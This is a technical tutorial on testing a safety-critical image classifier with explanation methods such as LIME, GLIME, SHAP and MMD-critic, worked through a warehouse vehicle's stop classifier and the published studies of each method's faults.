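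Explaining all 10,000 situations at ten minutes per picture would take one computer 69 days. Faster hardware would reduce this time, but explanations of different pictures are also hard to compare. The word "Posting" is the same component in every post, whereas a patch in one picture has no counterpart in the next. Ribeiro and colleagues left this problem for future work. For the stop classifier, a person or another program would have to name the patches, for example "box", "vest" or "crouching person".

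Even with named patches, submodular pick can miss rare hazards. Suppose boxes appear in 6,400 situations with an average amount of 0.25. Their importance is √(0.25 × 6,400) = 40. Crouching people have a higher average amount, 0.4, but appear in only 40 situations, so their importance is √(0.4 × 40) = 4. Any object with an average amount of 0.25 has a higher importance than crouching people if it appears in more than 64 situations. A warehouse contains many such objects, including pallets, ladders and floor markings. An engineer who reads six explanations is therefore unlikely to see one with a crouching worker.

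The chances are even worse if the network fails to recognise crouching people. Hiding the worker then doesn't change the score, so the component has an amount of zero in all 40 explanations and therefore an importance of zero. Submodular pick favours components that influence the network, so it might still select one of these situations because of a box in the background, but never because of the worker.

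Six randomly chosen situations have only a 2.4 percent chance of including a crouching worker, so the engineer does better to take the cases directly from the hazard analysis. Explaining the decisions for all 40 crouching workers would take less than seven hours, even at 2016 speeds.

### From an explanation to a test

A test procedure based on explanations has six steps:

1. Choose cases from the hazard analysis, including some that the network classifies correctly. The warehouse cases would include standing, crouching and partly hidden workers in good and poor light.
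2. Explain each case with LIME, and keep the scores of the individual variants. Because LIME's random sampling can change the result, repeat each explanation. For *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025), researchers ran LIME 20 times for each heart patient they examined.
3. State the suspected reliance in a form that a test can refute, for example "The network returns 'stop' for a standing worker only if he wears a reflective vest."
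4. Build counter-examples, which are pairs of situations that differ only in the suspected cue.
5. Run the network on both situations in each pair and count how often the output changes. Decide beforehand how many changes are acceptable.
6. Record the hypothesis, the pairs, the outputs and the version of the network, even if the test refutes the hypothesis.

The fourth step needs the most care. The best counter-examples are new photographs of the same worker in the same place. Editing existing pictures takes less work, but the network may react to traces of the editing. Different changes also test different things about the network.

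| Change | What the engineer learns if the output changes |
|---|---|
| The worker takes off his vest | The network needs the vest, and the vehicle may hit workers without one |
| The worker covers only the reflective strips | The network needs the strips, not just the bright colour |
| Somebody hangs a vest on a shelf in an empty aisle | A vest alone is enough to stop the vehicle |
| The worker changes his trousers | The network may react to any small change, so the other results are hard to interpret |

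Suppose the engineer photographs each of 50 workers with and without a vest. The network returns "stop" for all 50 with vests but "go" for 31 of them without. Changing the trousers changes the output for only one worker. The 31 wrong outputs show that the network has a fault, even if the LIME explanation that prompted the test was inaccurate.

If the output had not changed for any of the 50 photographs, the hypothesis would have failed, but the network could still miss some workers without vests. With no failures in 50 independent tests, she could only say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 6 percent, and only for workers and places like those in the photographs.

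Adebayo and colleagues test for reliance by adding a cue instead of removing it. They take pictures without the cue that the network doesn't assign to the suspected class, add the cue, and calculate the share that moves to that class, which they call the spurious score. In their experiments, a score above 0.85 meant that a network relied on the cue, and a score below 0.1 for every cue meant that it was normal. A safety engineer would need a much stricter limit, because a vehicle that misses one in twelve workers without a vest is not safe. She would also need to remove the cue, since adding vests to pictures reveals needless stops but not missed workers.

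*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates a similar procedure for text classifiers, without LIME. A language model suggests suspicious cues, and statistical tests keep those linked to a label in the training data. Another language model then edits a cue out of a text while preserving the meaning. A program checks that the cue is gone, and a separate language model checks that the meaning is unchanged. *UNMASK* then measures how much the classifier's output changes between the two versions.

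They applied this to two language networks, BERT and RoBERTa, trained on the same data. Of ten cues linked to the labels, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. So an engineer who finds that all recorded workers wear vests still doesn't know whether a particular network relies on the vest. The answer may also change when the developers retrain the stop classifier, so she should keep the pairs and rerun them on each new version.

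### Faults that explanations have helped to find since 2025

Recent examples in safety-related systems come mostly from medicine. Poudel and Veksler (2026), in *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons*, used LIME on three networks that detect lung cancer in CT scans with 93.75 to 98.61 percent accuracy. LIME mostly highlighted patches inside the lungs when the networks were right, and the chest wall or the background when they were wrong. A network that uses regions outside the lungs may fail at a hospital with different scanners.

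This is a plausible fault, but Poudel and Veksler didn't confirm it with counter-examples. Their test set contained only about 120 of the 1,190 scans, so the three networks can have made only about a dozen errors in total. A direct test would be to replace the background in correctly classified scans and check whether the outputs change.

Poudel and Veksler also found that the predictions of any two networks had a correlation of about 0.99, but their LIME explanations had a correlation of at most 0.25. They conclude that the networks reach the same diagnosis in different ways. If so, agreement between several networks is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. However, they don't report how closely two LIME runs on the same network agree, so some of the difference between explanations could come from LIME itself.

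The review *Deep learning for cardiovascular disease* describes a model that classified a high-risk heart patient as low-risk. According to LIME, the model gave too much weight to a normal resting electrocardiogram and too little to a raised level of NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart strain. An engineer can easily build counter-examples for data like these by changing the blood value and running the model again.

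Explanations can also guide the search for failures. *XMutant* (Chen, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that repeatedly alters a test input, concentrating on the parts that an explanation method marks as important, until the system fails. In tests on film reviews, XMutant guided by LIME caused a misclassification for 76 percent of the reviews within 100 rounds, compared with 32 percent for DeepJanus, an earlier tool that chooses its changes at random. But LIME was so slow that Chen and colleagues consider it unsuitable for generating tests. XMutant also reached 76 percent with Integrated Gradients, a faster method that uses the network's internal calculations.

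XMutant tested a driving system in a simulator, using explanation methods other than LIME. It started with 55 roads that the system had driven without a fault and changed their shape step by step. After 15 rounds, the best versions of XMutant had caused failures on 95 percent of the roads and DeepJanus on 65 percent. After 30 rounds, the figures were 95 and 84 percent, so the explanations mainly saved time. Nobody has to trust the explanation in these tests, because a car that leaves the road in the simulator has failed regardless of why that road was chosen.

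Explanations are much less reliable for deciding which individual outputs are wrong. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on chest X-rays from one American hospital and tested them on X-rays from that hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47 and 66 percent of the abnormalities the networks reported were false alarms. The researchers measured how strongly each explanation concentrated on the chest rather than the rest of the image, and checked whether correct reports scored higher than false alarms.

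They calculated how often a random correct report scored higher than a random false alarm. Guessing would give 50 percent. For one network, the LIME result was 50 percent at the original hospital, 41 percent at Stanford and 60 percent in Hanoi. For the other, it was between 47 and 54 percent at all three sites. The false alarms usually had explanations that looked as anatomically reasonable as those of the correct reports. The network's own confidence distinguished the two better, at 61 to 69 percent.

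These results seem to contradict those of Poudel and Veksler. The X-ray study is better evidence here because it covers hundreds of pictures for most sites, even for LIME, and uses a fixed measure instead of visual judgement. It also suggests why knowing where the evidence is may not help. A network that wrongly reports a tumour has usually responded to something in the chest that resembles one. The stop classifier might likewise mistake a rolled-up tarpaulin for a crouching person, and LIME would correctly highlight the tarpaulin.

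Chapagai and colleagues found the most serious fault by comparing outputs with labels, without using any explanations. One network detected 42.4 percent of the cases of oedema, or fluid in the lungs, at the original hospital but only 0.8 percent at Stanford. For the stop classifier, the same comparison for each hazard group should come before any use of LIME.

People often take a reasonable-looking explanation as confirmation. *Explainable ensemble transfer learning for skin lesion classification with multi-method explainability validation* shows LIME pictures whose highlighted patches cover the lesions, and concludes from these and two similar methods that the model uses the right features. The survey *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* criticises several studies that used LIME on brain scans for not justifying the choice or not validating the explanations. An engineer who looks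 only for implausible explanations will miss faults like the dependence on a vest, because a highlighted worker in a highlighted vest looks reasonable.

### Whether LIME is a white-box method

Morikawa and Matsubara graded LIME "partial" for white-box verification, although it uses only a network's inputs and outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues write that it treats the model as a black box. LIME would therefore give the same explanations for two networks with different layers if they gave every picture the same score and it used the same variants.

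LIME therefore contributes nothing to structural coverage. An engineer who has used it to explain the network's decisions on all 40 crouching workers still cannot state which parts of the network she has tested and which remain, whereas a tester of the four-line program can state which conditions in line 2 her tests have exercised. The engineer could measure neuron coverage while LIME runs the network on its variants, but she would be measuring the coverage achieved by those partly grey pictures, not by the explanations. It would probably be high anyway, because high neuron coverage is easy to reach.

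The grade of "partial" makes more sense given the purpose of a white-box review. A reviewer who reads line 2 wants to know whether the vehicle stops for an acceptable reason, such as a short distance to an object. LIME and a set of counter-examples can help answer the same question for a network's individual decisions. They also help meet Salay and Czarnecki's proposed requirement to establish why a classifier passed or failed a test. But if an engineer counted LIME towards the structural coverage that a standard requires, the right grade would be "no".

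Other methods do examine the inside of a network. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes monitoring the features that a network computes between the camera image and its output. The paper acknowledges that a full white-box explanation of every decision is not feasible, because modern networks are too large and their parts too entangled.

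Access to a network's internal values doesn't guarantee a more useful explanation either. Chapagai and colleagues also tested Grad-CAM, which uses the values in one of the network's last layers. On the network where LIME reached 50, 41 and 60 percent, Grad-CAM reached 48, 49 and 62 percent.

The engineer should list the counter-examples in the test records as black-box tests, each with its expected output, and give the LIME explanation as the reason for choosing them. Similarly, the tester of the four-line program wrote a test for the emergency button because she had read line 2.

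## Checking whether a LIME explanation is faithful to the model

A LIME explanation is faithful if the components it highlights influence the network's output in the same direction as the fitted amounts, and to roughly the same extent. An engineer who uses LIME only to choose counter-examples can tolerate an unfaithful explanation, because she tests the network anyway. She needs a faithful one if she uses the explanation itself as evidence, for example that the stop classifier responds to workers and not just to their vests.

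*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) sorts LIME's known problems into locality, fidelity, interpretability, stability and efficiency. It notes that someone who gets inconsistent explanations doesn't know which part of the process caused them. A tester can often find the cause by changing one setting at a time.

### Random sampling

LIME draws its variants at random, so two runs on the same picture can highlight different patches. Tan, Tian and Li measured this in *GLIME* (2023) on one photograph from each of 100 classes. They ran LIME on each photograph with ten different random seeds and compared the 20 highest-ranked patches from every pair of runs. They used the Jaccard index, which is the number of patches on both lists divided by the number on at least one. At the default kernel width, the index was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 variants, which corresponds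 to only 11 or 12 shared patches out of 20.

Tan and colleagues trace the instability to the weights. Suppose a picture has 20 patches and the kernel width σ is 0.25. If D is the Euclidean distance, D² equals the number of hidden patches, so a variant with one hidden patch has a weight of exp(−16), or about 1 in 9 million. With ten hidden patches, the weight is about 10⁻⁷⁰. Most variants hide about half of the patches, and only one in 50,000 hides fewer than two, so nearly all variants have almost no weight. The standard program also penalises large amounts, and this penalty then outweighs the data. It pushes every amount towards zero, and chance largely determines their order.

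A tester can recognise this error because the ranking changes with the random seed and settles as she adds variants. Agreement between runs shows only that LIME has drawn enough variants. In the earlier example, LIME used all four combinations of the outline and the vest, so every run would produce the same misleading amounts.

### What the amounts approach with unlimited variants

In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) derived the values that LIME's amounts approach as the number of variants grows. They analysed the default version for tables, which divides each feature into bands, normally four, that contain equal shares of the data. For each variant, LIME draws a random band for every feature and then a value within that band. A component counts as present if the value lies in the same band as in the original input.

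Some of the results are reassuring. A feature that the model doesn't use gets an amount of zero, and if the model is linear, each amount is proportional to the model's own coefficient. But the factor of proportionality depends on the bands and can be zero or negative. For a very large kernel width and p bands, the formula is

amount = p / (p − 1) × (average score with the feature in its original band − average score of all variants).

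Suppose the stop classifier's score falls steadily from 0.9 for an object at 0 metres to 0.1 at 8 metres, and the recorded distances cover this range evenly.

| Number of bands | Object at | Its band | Average score in the band | Average score of all variants | Amount for distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.9 m | 2 to 4 m | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 4.1 m | 4 to 6 m | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.13 |
| 5 | 3.9 m | 3.2 to 4.8 m | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

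Moving the object by 20 centimetres reverses the sign of the amount LIME assigns to distance, although the network's score hardly changes. With five bands, distance disappears from the explanation even though the network depends on it. Garreau and von Luxburg produced the same effect with a linear model of ten features, where changing from four bands to five brought all the amounts close to zero.

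The weight LIME gives a distance band compares that band with the others, so the engineer can't use it to work out how the score would change if the object came closer. LIME also gives the same explanation for any two inputs that fall in the same band for every feature, even if one object is 2.1 metres away and the other 3.9. To detect these errors, she can change the number of bands or move the input slightly across a boundary.

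### Kernel width

*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) shows that, in a simplified version of LIME, the kernel width alone can remove a feature from an explanation. The model being explained added 10 times one feature, subtracted 10 times another, and ignored eight more. At a kernel width of 1, LIME gave the first two features coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, although both affect the output equally strongly. At a width of 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation.

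This cannot happen for a linear model in the default version for tables, because the width has no effect on the amounts. For non-linear models, the width does affect them. In a test with wine data, one feature's amount changed sign as the width varied, so a tester could have reported that the feature counted for or against the prediction, depending on the width chosen.

In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) tested LIME on synthetic data for which they knew the features that mattered. The data had eight features, and the researchers used a decision tree to divide the cases into six groups. Within each group, three features determined the label. They trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one case from each group. In three of the groups, LIME mostly chose the features that the tree had used to form the groups, instead of the three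 that determined the label within them. For one of these cases, the researchers reduced the radius within which LIME draws its variants to a tenth, and LIME then found the right three features.

The known truth describes how the researchers generated the labels, which could differ from what the forest learned. The result with the smaller radius suggests that the forest learned the right features in at least that group. The experiment also shows that many runs can produce the same features even when those features explain the wrong thing.

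Garreau and von Luxburg recommend a wide neighbourhood because a narrow one shrinks all of LIME's coefficients towards zero, whereas Zhang and colleagues got a better local explanation by sampling closer to the input. A wide neighbourhood is appropriate for finding out what matters across many warehouse situations, and a narrow one for finding out what would change a particular decision.

A width is also hard to interpret unless the tester reports the distance measure. In *LIMEtree*, Sokol and Flach (2020) use the cosine distance, which depends only on the share of hidden patches. With half the patches hidden and a width of 0.25, their formula gives a weight of about 0.5, compared with 10⁻⁷⁰ in the Euclidean example above.

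### Image segments

In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of components matters for a network that sorts scanned documents into types such as invoices and forms. They compared superpixels from two programs, Quickshift and SLIC, with boxes around the printed text and with regular grids.

| Components | Agreement between runs | Local fit (R²) | Insertion | Deletion |
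|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Text boxes | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes, with the rest of the page as one component | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

Agreement here is the average Spearman correlation between the rankings from two runs, where 1 means the same order. For the deletion score, the researchers hid components from most to least important and recorded the network's score at each step. A low deletion score is good because hiding important components should reduce the network's score quickly. For the insertion score, they revealed components in the same order, and a high value is good.

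The text boxes did well on all four measures, but no single measure would have been enough to choose them. The components in the last row had the best local fit but the worst deletion score. Quickshift had a good deletion score but the worst insertion score, perhaps because blacking out almost any part of a page disrupts the network's prediction.

Many of the documents also carry identification codes, a known shortcut that networks can use to guess the document type. LIME revealed this shortcut when its components followed the page layout, but superpixels often obscured it. A shelf label that appears only in photographs with workers could give the stop classifier a similar shortcut, and LIME cannot single out the label if a superpixel program merges it with the shelf. The engineer can avoid this by drawing some components by hand, such as the worker, the vest and any labels, and checking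 whether the explanation still highlights the same object.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, while a score for the whole group can be correct. Scoring smaller components is therefore not always better, but an engineer who scores groups has to find the right ones.

### Variants unlike any real input

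The network's response to a partly hidden picture may be a poor guide to its response to real ones. Many versions of LIME fill a hidden patch with its average colour, which barely changes a patch of uniform colour and can leave the outline of an object visible. Sokol and Flach give the example of a photograph of a dog, divided into 11 patches, which the network classified as "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83 percent. With all but one patch filled with its average colour, the probability was still 77 percent. When they used black instead, the network's top prediction was "Siberian husky", at 59 percent.

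LIME has a similar problem with tabular data. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that it samples each feature separately and ignores correlations. It could combine a distance reading of 0.5 metres with other values that describe an empty aisle, and the fitted weights would partly reflect the network's response to this impossible situation.

*Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) replaces hidden patches with plausible content from an image generator. It compares the altered pictures with real ones using the Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when the two sets are more alike. Pictures filled in by the paper's method, LILI, scored 6.7, while those filled with the usual average colour scored 30.5. LIME-G, an earlier method with an older generator, scored 56.5, so generated content isn't always more realistic than a plain colour.

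A good generator can also restore what was hidden. In one picture, LIME had selected a patch with three rose hips, but small parts of them were still visible at its edge, and the generator used these to redraw the rose hips. Lindl and colleagues prevented this by enlarging the hidden area by a few pixels. In a warehouse picture, a generator might restore a worker's torso from his visible legs. The network's score would then stay the same, and LIME would wrongly rate the torso as unimportant.

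To detect errors of this kind, the tester should look at a sample of the variants and repeat the explanation with a different fill.

### Components that depend on each other

The vest example showed that a linear surrogate cannot represent components that work only together. It also cannot represent components that can replace each other, as in a second network for which either the outline or the vest is enough.

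| Outline | Vest | Score if the network needs both | Score if it needs only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| visible | visible | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| visible | hidden | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| hidden | visible | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| hidden | hidden | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The first network misses a worker without a vest, while the second stops for him. With equal weights, however, LIME gives the outline and the vest 0.35 each for both networks, with an R² of 0.67 in each case. Only the intercept differs, and explanations usually leave it out.

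The dog photograph shows the same effect in a real network. LIME gave the two most important patches weights of 0.4 and 0.3. With only the first visible, the probability was 77 percent, and adding the second raised it by just 4 percentage points.

A low R² that doesn't improve with more variants is the usual sign of this error. The surrogate for the second network also predicts a score of 1.075 for the original picture, which is impossible for a probability.

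Sokol and Flach's LIMEtree replaces the linear surrogate with a regression tree. A tree that splits first on whether the outline is visible and then on whether the vest is visible reproduces all four scores for either network. Sokol and Flach guarantee a perfect match with the network under certain conditions. However, 11 patches allow 2,048 combinations, and a tree with a different score for each would be too large to read. Even a perfect match covers only the partly hidden pictures, so the tree doesn't solve the problem of unrealistic variants.

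### A limit on what feature scores can show

Engineers sometimes prefer SHAP and Integrated Gradients because they have mathematical properties that LIME lacks. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that two of these properties limit what the scores can show. Their theorem has four conditions:

- The method is complete, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output for a set of comparison inputs, called the baseline.
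- The method is linear. If the model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, every feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.
- The feature can vary around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the range that interests the engineer.
- The possible models include ones that behave in any of the ways she wants to distinguish within that range and consist of straight pieces outside it. Moderately large neural networks meet this condition.

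Under these conditions, she cannot reliably tell from the scores alone which of two behaviours the model has near the input. Any rule she uses to decide guarantees some rate of correct answers for each behaviour, and these two rates add up to at most 1, which she could achieve by tossing a coin.

For example, suppose two models use only the distance to the nearest object. Both return a "stop" score of 0.6 at 3 metres and an average of 0.4 over the baseline, so a complete method must attribute 0.2 to distance in both cases. But the first model's score may rise as the object comes closer, while the second model's falls.

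The theorem covers SHAP and Integrated Gradients but not LIME, whose amounts need not add up in this way. LIME may not differ much in practice, since *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) found that for smooth models LIME's amounts resemble Integrated Gradients scores summed over each patch.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They changed one feature at a time, recorded how the network responded, and checked whether each method's scores had predicted the response. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tabular datasets but not on the image datasets. The image results are weak evidence about ordinary LIME, because the version they tested scored single pixels and used only 100 noisy copies of each image, fewer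 than the number of pixels.

They recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model directly. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs of the model give a more than 90 percent chance of detecting whether small changes to ten pixels alter the output by more than 1 percent, with no false alarms. The calculation assumes a known limit on how fast the output can change, which an engineer may not have for the stop classifier.

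### When methods disagree

Lindl and colleagues used LIME with eight different fill colours on a photograph that the network had classified as a band-aid. Neither LIME-G nor any of the eight LIME explanations ranked the band-aid as the most important patch; only LILI did. They consider LILI right because the network's gradients, which measure its response to tiny changes in each pixel, also point to the band-aid. But gradients are another explanation method, so their agreement with LILI is not an independent check. Running the network on a photograph of the same scene without the band-aid would give better evidence.

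Two methods can give different results without either being wrong. Suppose an engineer hides one component at a time and records how far the score falls. For the network that needs both the outline and the vest, hiding either one lowers the score by 0.7. For the network that needs only one of them, no matter which, hiding either one lowers it by zero. LIME gives each component 0.35 for both networks because it averages over the combinations. An engineer who wants to know what happens when a worker takes off his vest should hide the vest alone, or photograph the worker without it.

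When explanation methods disagree, the engineer has to state what each method measures and which measurement is relevant to the requirement. Choosing the most plausible explanation, or averaging several, would not resolve the disagreement.

### What improved versions fix

Drawing more variants reduces random differences but takes longer, and it does not correct any of the other errors. Some versions of LIME use a statistical test to determine how many variants are enough. Tan and colleagues note that this greatly increases computing time.

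GLIME draws variants close to the input instead of drawing them everywhere and then giving most of them tiny weights. Two of its versions produced stable explanations with 200 to 400 variants. One hides patches, as LIME does. But under the GLIME paper's formula, a width of 0.25 means hiding each patch with a probability of about 1 in 9 million. Nearly all of a few hundred variants would then be copies of the original picture, and runs can agree on those without revealing anything about the network. The other version adds random noise to the picture and needs no fill colour, but the network's response to faint noise doesn't show how it responds when a vest is missing.

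Ten people rated how well the explanations helped them understand the network's errors, on a scale from 1 to 5. GLIME averaged 3.42 and LIME 2.33. These ratings measure how helpful people found the explanations, not how faithful the explanations were to the network.

DLIME, a deterministic version of LIME, avoids random sampling, so every run gives the same result. It groups the training data and fits the surrogate to real records from the group nearest the input, instead of artificial ones. But Tan and colleagues warn that the surrogate may be a poor local approximation. For example, the group nearest a crouching worker could consist mostly of cardboard boxes.

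Bayesian versions of LIME start with assumptions about the likely amounts, update them with the network's scores, and report a range for each amount to show its uncertainty. This can make explanations based on few variants more stable. But if the starting assumptions are strong, runs may agree because of them rather than the network. The range also doesn't cover the error from using a linear surrogate. In the vest example, it would narrow around 0.35 as the number of variants grew.

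Formally guaranteed explanations instead name a set of components that determines the output, whatever the other components contain. For the network that needs both cues, this set is the outline and the vest together, while for the other network either one is enough. An engineer can also test for this guarantee to check LIME. If LIME's highest-ranked components do not guarantee "stop", some input contains them and still gets "go". LIME's amounts may still be correct, but she cannot claim that these components alone make the vehicle stop.

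A verifier can check every combination of a few image components that are each either visible or hidden. A guarantee that covers all possible pixels in the rest of the picture requires proving a rule about the network, which Wurm showed to be very hard in general. The set of components may also have to include most of the picture, because the guarantee must hold even if the rest contains absurd content.

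### An acceptance check before using an explanation as evidence

Before running LIME, the team should write down the claim, such as "the network returns 'stop' for this worker because of his outline, whether or not he wears a vest", and fix the settings and pass marks. Otherwise it could try different settings until the explanation looks right.

| Check | What to record | What the literature offers | What the project decides |
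|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat with at least ten seeds | Average rank correlation and overlap of the top components | Correlations from 0.43 to 0.98 on documents, depending on the components | Minimum agreement |
| Halve and double the kernel width | Components that change sign or drop out | Evidence that both can happen, but no standard range | Range of widths |
| Change the components and the fill | Whether the same object remains most important | Text boxes worked better than superpixels on documents | Components that match the hazards |
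| Measure the local fit | R², and the surrogate's errors on variants near the decision threshold | Average R² from 0.22 to 0.57 on documents | Minimum R² and largest acceptable error |
| Change the real input | Share of outputs that change | Adebayo and colleagues' limits of 0.85 and 0.1 for planted cues | Acceptable number of failures |

The measurements in the first four rows have no established pass marks. Ten seeds is the number Tan and colleagues used, while Zhang and colleagues ran LIME 100 times per case. A project might require a rank correlation of at least 0.9, but it would have to justify that number itself. A minimum R² of 0.9 would have excluded every set of components that Telnoff and colleagues tested on documents, including those that revealed the shortcut.

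As well as checking R², the team should compare the surrogate's prediction with the model's actual decision. In the vest example, the surrogate wrongly predicts that the vehicle stops for a worker without a vest, so the team should reject the explanation for this claim even if they accept R² values as low as 0.6.

The limits in the last row are too lenient for a vehicle, so the team has to derive its own from the risk of the hazard.

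The first four checks can rule out an explanation, but passing them all doesn't confirm the claim. The claim is false if the network returns "go" for the same worker without his vest, even if the explanation passed every check. If the network stops for all the workers photographed without vests, the photographs support the claim even if the explanation failed a check.

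## Validating data and outputs with prototypes and criticisms

An engineer will think to photograph workers without vests only after somebody suspects that the vests matter. To find out what else is rare in the data, she would have to look through all 10,000 situations, but MMD-critic can pick out a few dozen that are worth her time. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) developed it in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!* to select criticisms as well as prototypes, because typical examples alone rarely convey how complex a data set is.

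### How MMD-critic chooses prototypes

MMD-critic compares examples with a kernel, a function that gives every pair of examples a similarity. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel:

similarity = exp(−γ × d²)

Here d is the distance between the features of two examples, and γ (gamma) determines how quickly the similarity falls with distance. Every example has a similarity of 1 to itself. At a distance of 1, the similarity is 0.90 for γ = 0.1, 0.37 for γ = 1, and less than 0.0001 for γ = 10.

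The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how much two sets of examples differ. Its square is

MMD² = A + B − 2C

where A is the average similarity within the data, B the average similarity among the prototypes, and C the average similarity between the data and the prototypes. MMD-critic looks for the prototypes that make MMD² small. Since A is the same for every selection, this means making the following score large:

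J = 2C − B

In a talk also titled *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, Jitkrittum (2017) labels 2C "relevance" and B "redundancy". A good prototype resembles many examples in the data but few of the other prototypes.

Suppose an engineer has ten images: six taken in daylight, three at night and one of a crouching worker. Images from the same group have a similarity of 1, and those from different groups have a similarity of 0. A single daylight image resembles six of the ten images, including itself, so C is 0.6. B is 1 because the image is compared only with itself, and J is 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2.

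Trying every possible selection would take too long for a large data set. MMD-critic instead works greedily, adding whichever image gives the highest J at each step:

| Candidate | J as first prototype | J as second prototype | J as third prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight image | **0.2** | 0.2 | **0.44** |
| Night image | −0.4 | **0.4** | 0.24 |
| Crouching worker | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.33 |

The third prototype is a second daylight image. With these similarities, MMD² is the sum of the squared differences between each group's share of the data and its share of the prototypes. Two daylight images and one night image give shares of 67, 33 and 0 percent, close to the 60, 30 and 10 percent in the data. If the crouching worker were the third prototype, he would make up a third of the prototypes but only a tenth of the data.

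### When the greedy search comes with a guarantee

The greedy search is guaranteed to reach at least 63 percent of the best possible J if J meets two conditions, the same guarantee as for LIME's submodular pick. Adding an example must never lower J. J must also be submodular, which means that adding an example to a selection never raises J by more than adding it to a smaller selection contained in the first.

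Szabó (2017), in another talk on the paper, goes through the proof that J has both properties if the similarity between any two different examples is at most 1/(n³ + 2n² − 2n − 3) of an example's similarity to itself, where n is the number of examples. With ten images the limit is 1/1,177, and the images within each group above have a similarity of 1, so the guarantee doesn't apply. J falls from 0.44 to 0.425 at best when the engineer adds a fourth prototype, whichever image they choose.

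For 10,000 situations, the limit is about one in a trillion. A Gaussian kernel can meet it if γ is large enough and no two situations are identical, but every situation then resembles only itself. J is therefore close to 2/n − 1/m for any m prototypes, so the guarantee holds for a practically arbitrary choice.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the greedy search can work well without them. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes the objective as approximately submodular. For safety work, an engineer should treat the prototypes as a useful selection and claim the 63 percent guarantee only if she has checked that the similarities meet the conditions.

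### How MMD-critic chooses criticisms

To find regions that the prototypes represent badly, MMD-critic calculates the witness function for every example x:

witness(x) = average similarity of x to the data − average similarity of x to the prototypes

A positive value means that examples like x are more common in the data than among the prototypes, and a negative value means they are less common. MMD-critic searches for values with a large magnitude, whether positive or negative.

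| Image | Witness with two prototypes (one daylight, one night) | Witness with three prototypes (two daylight, one night) |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight image | 0.1 | −0.07 |
| Night image | −0.2 | −0.03 |
| Crouching worker | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The crouching worker ranks first with three prototypes, but the night images rank first with two because they make up half of the prototypes and only 30 percent of the data. An engineer who overlooked the minus sign might conclude that the data need more night images. She should keep the sign for every criticism and look at the positive ones first.

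In this example, a group without a prototype scores its share of the data, so the 40 crouching workers among 10,000 situations would score only 0.004. Suppose the rest are 6,300 daylight and 3,660 night images, and the engineer asks for ten prototypes. MMD-critic selects six daylight and four night images, which leaves scores of 0.03 for daylight and −0.034 for night. Both groups outrank the crouching workers because their scores are larger in absolute value.

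The crouching workers rank first only when the prototypes match the share of every other group to within 0.4 percentage points. With m prototypes, each group's share of the prototypes is a multiple of 1/m, so a close enough match can take more than a hundred prototypes. A CORELS rule list also misses such rare cases, because they are too few to justify a rule. The engineer can make the crouching workers more likely to rank first by running MMD-critic on part of the data, such as the situations that show a person. If there are 400 of these and 40 show a crouching worker, the crouching workers score 0.1, as they did among the ten images.

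Finally, MMD-critic adds a diversity term to avoid choosing near-copies of one unusual image. The term is the logarithm of the determinant of the matrix of similarities among the criticisms. For two criticisms with similarity s, it equals log(1 − s²), which is 0 if they have nothing in common, −0.29 at a similarity of 0.5, and minus infinity if they are identical.

These penalties are large compared with witness scores of 0.1 or less, so the diversity term can decide most of the selection after the first criticism. Jitkrittum asks what would happen without this term. With it, 40 similar crouching workers may produce only one criticism, so the engineer has to search the data for similar situations to find out whether the case is unique or has occurred 40 times.

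### Giving the prototypes weights

ProtoDash (Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi, 2017), a later method, gives each prototype a non-negative weight, so one prototype can represent many examples. From the ten images, it first selects a daylight image with a weight of 0.6, then a night image with a weight of 0.3. A second daylight image would now add nothing, so the third prototype is the image of the crouching worker, with a weight of 0.1.

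ProtoDash also works with any symmetric positive definite kernel, so it doesn't need the tiny similarities that MMD-critic's guarantee requires. Its own guarantee is weaker and depends on the kernel and the data. Gurumoorthy and colleagues treat the examples farthest from the prototypes, or those with the least weight, as criticisms.

Real daylight images differ from each other, which limits the advantage. Some kinds will still be poorly represented after the first daylight prototype. If these leave a gap larger than 0.004, ProtoDash selects them before the crouching workers.

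### Covering each class with labelled examples

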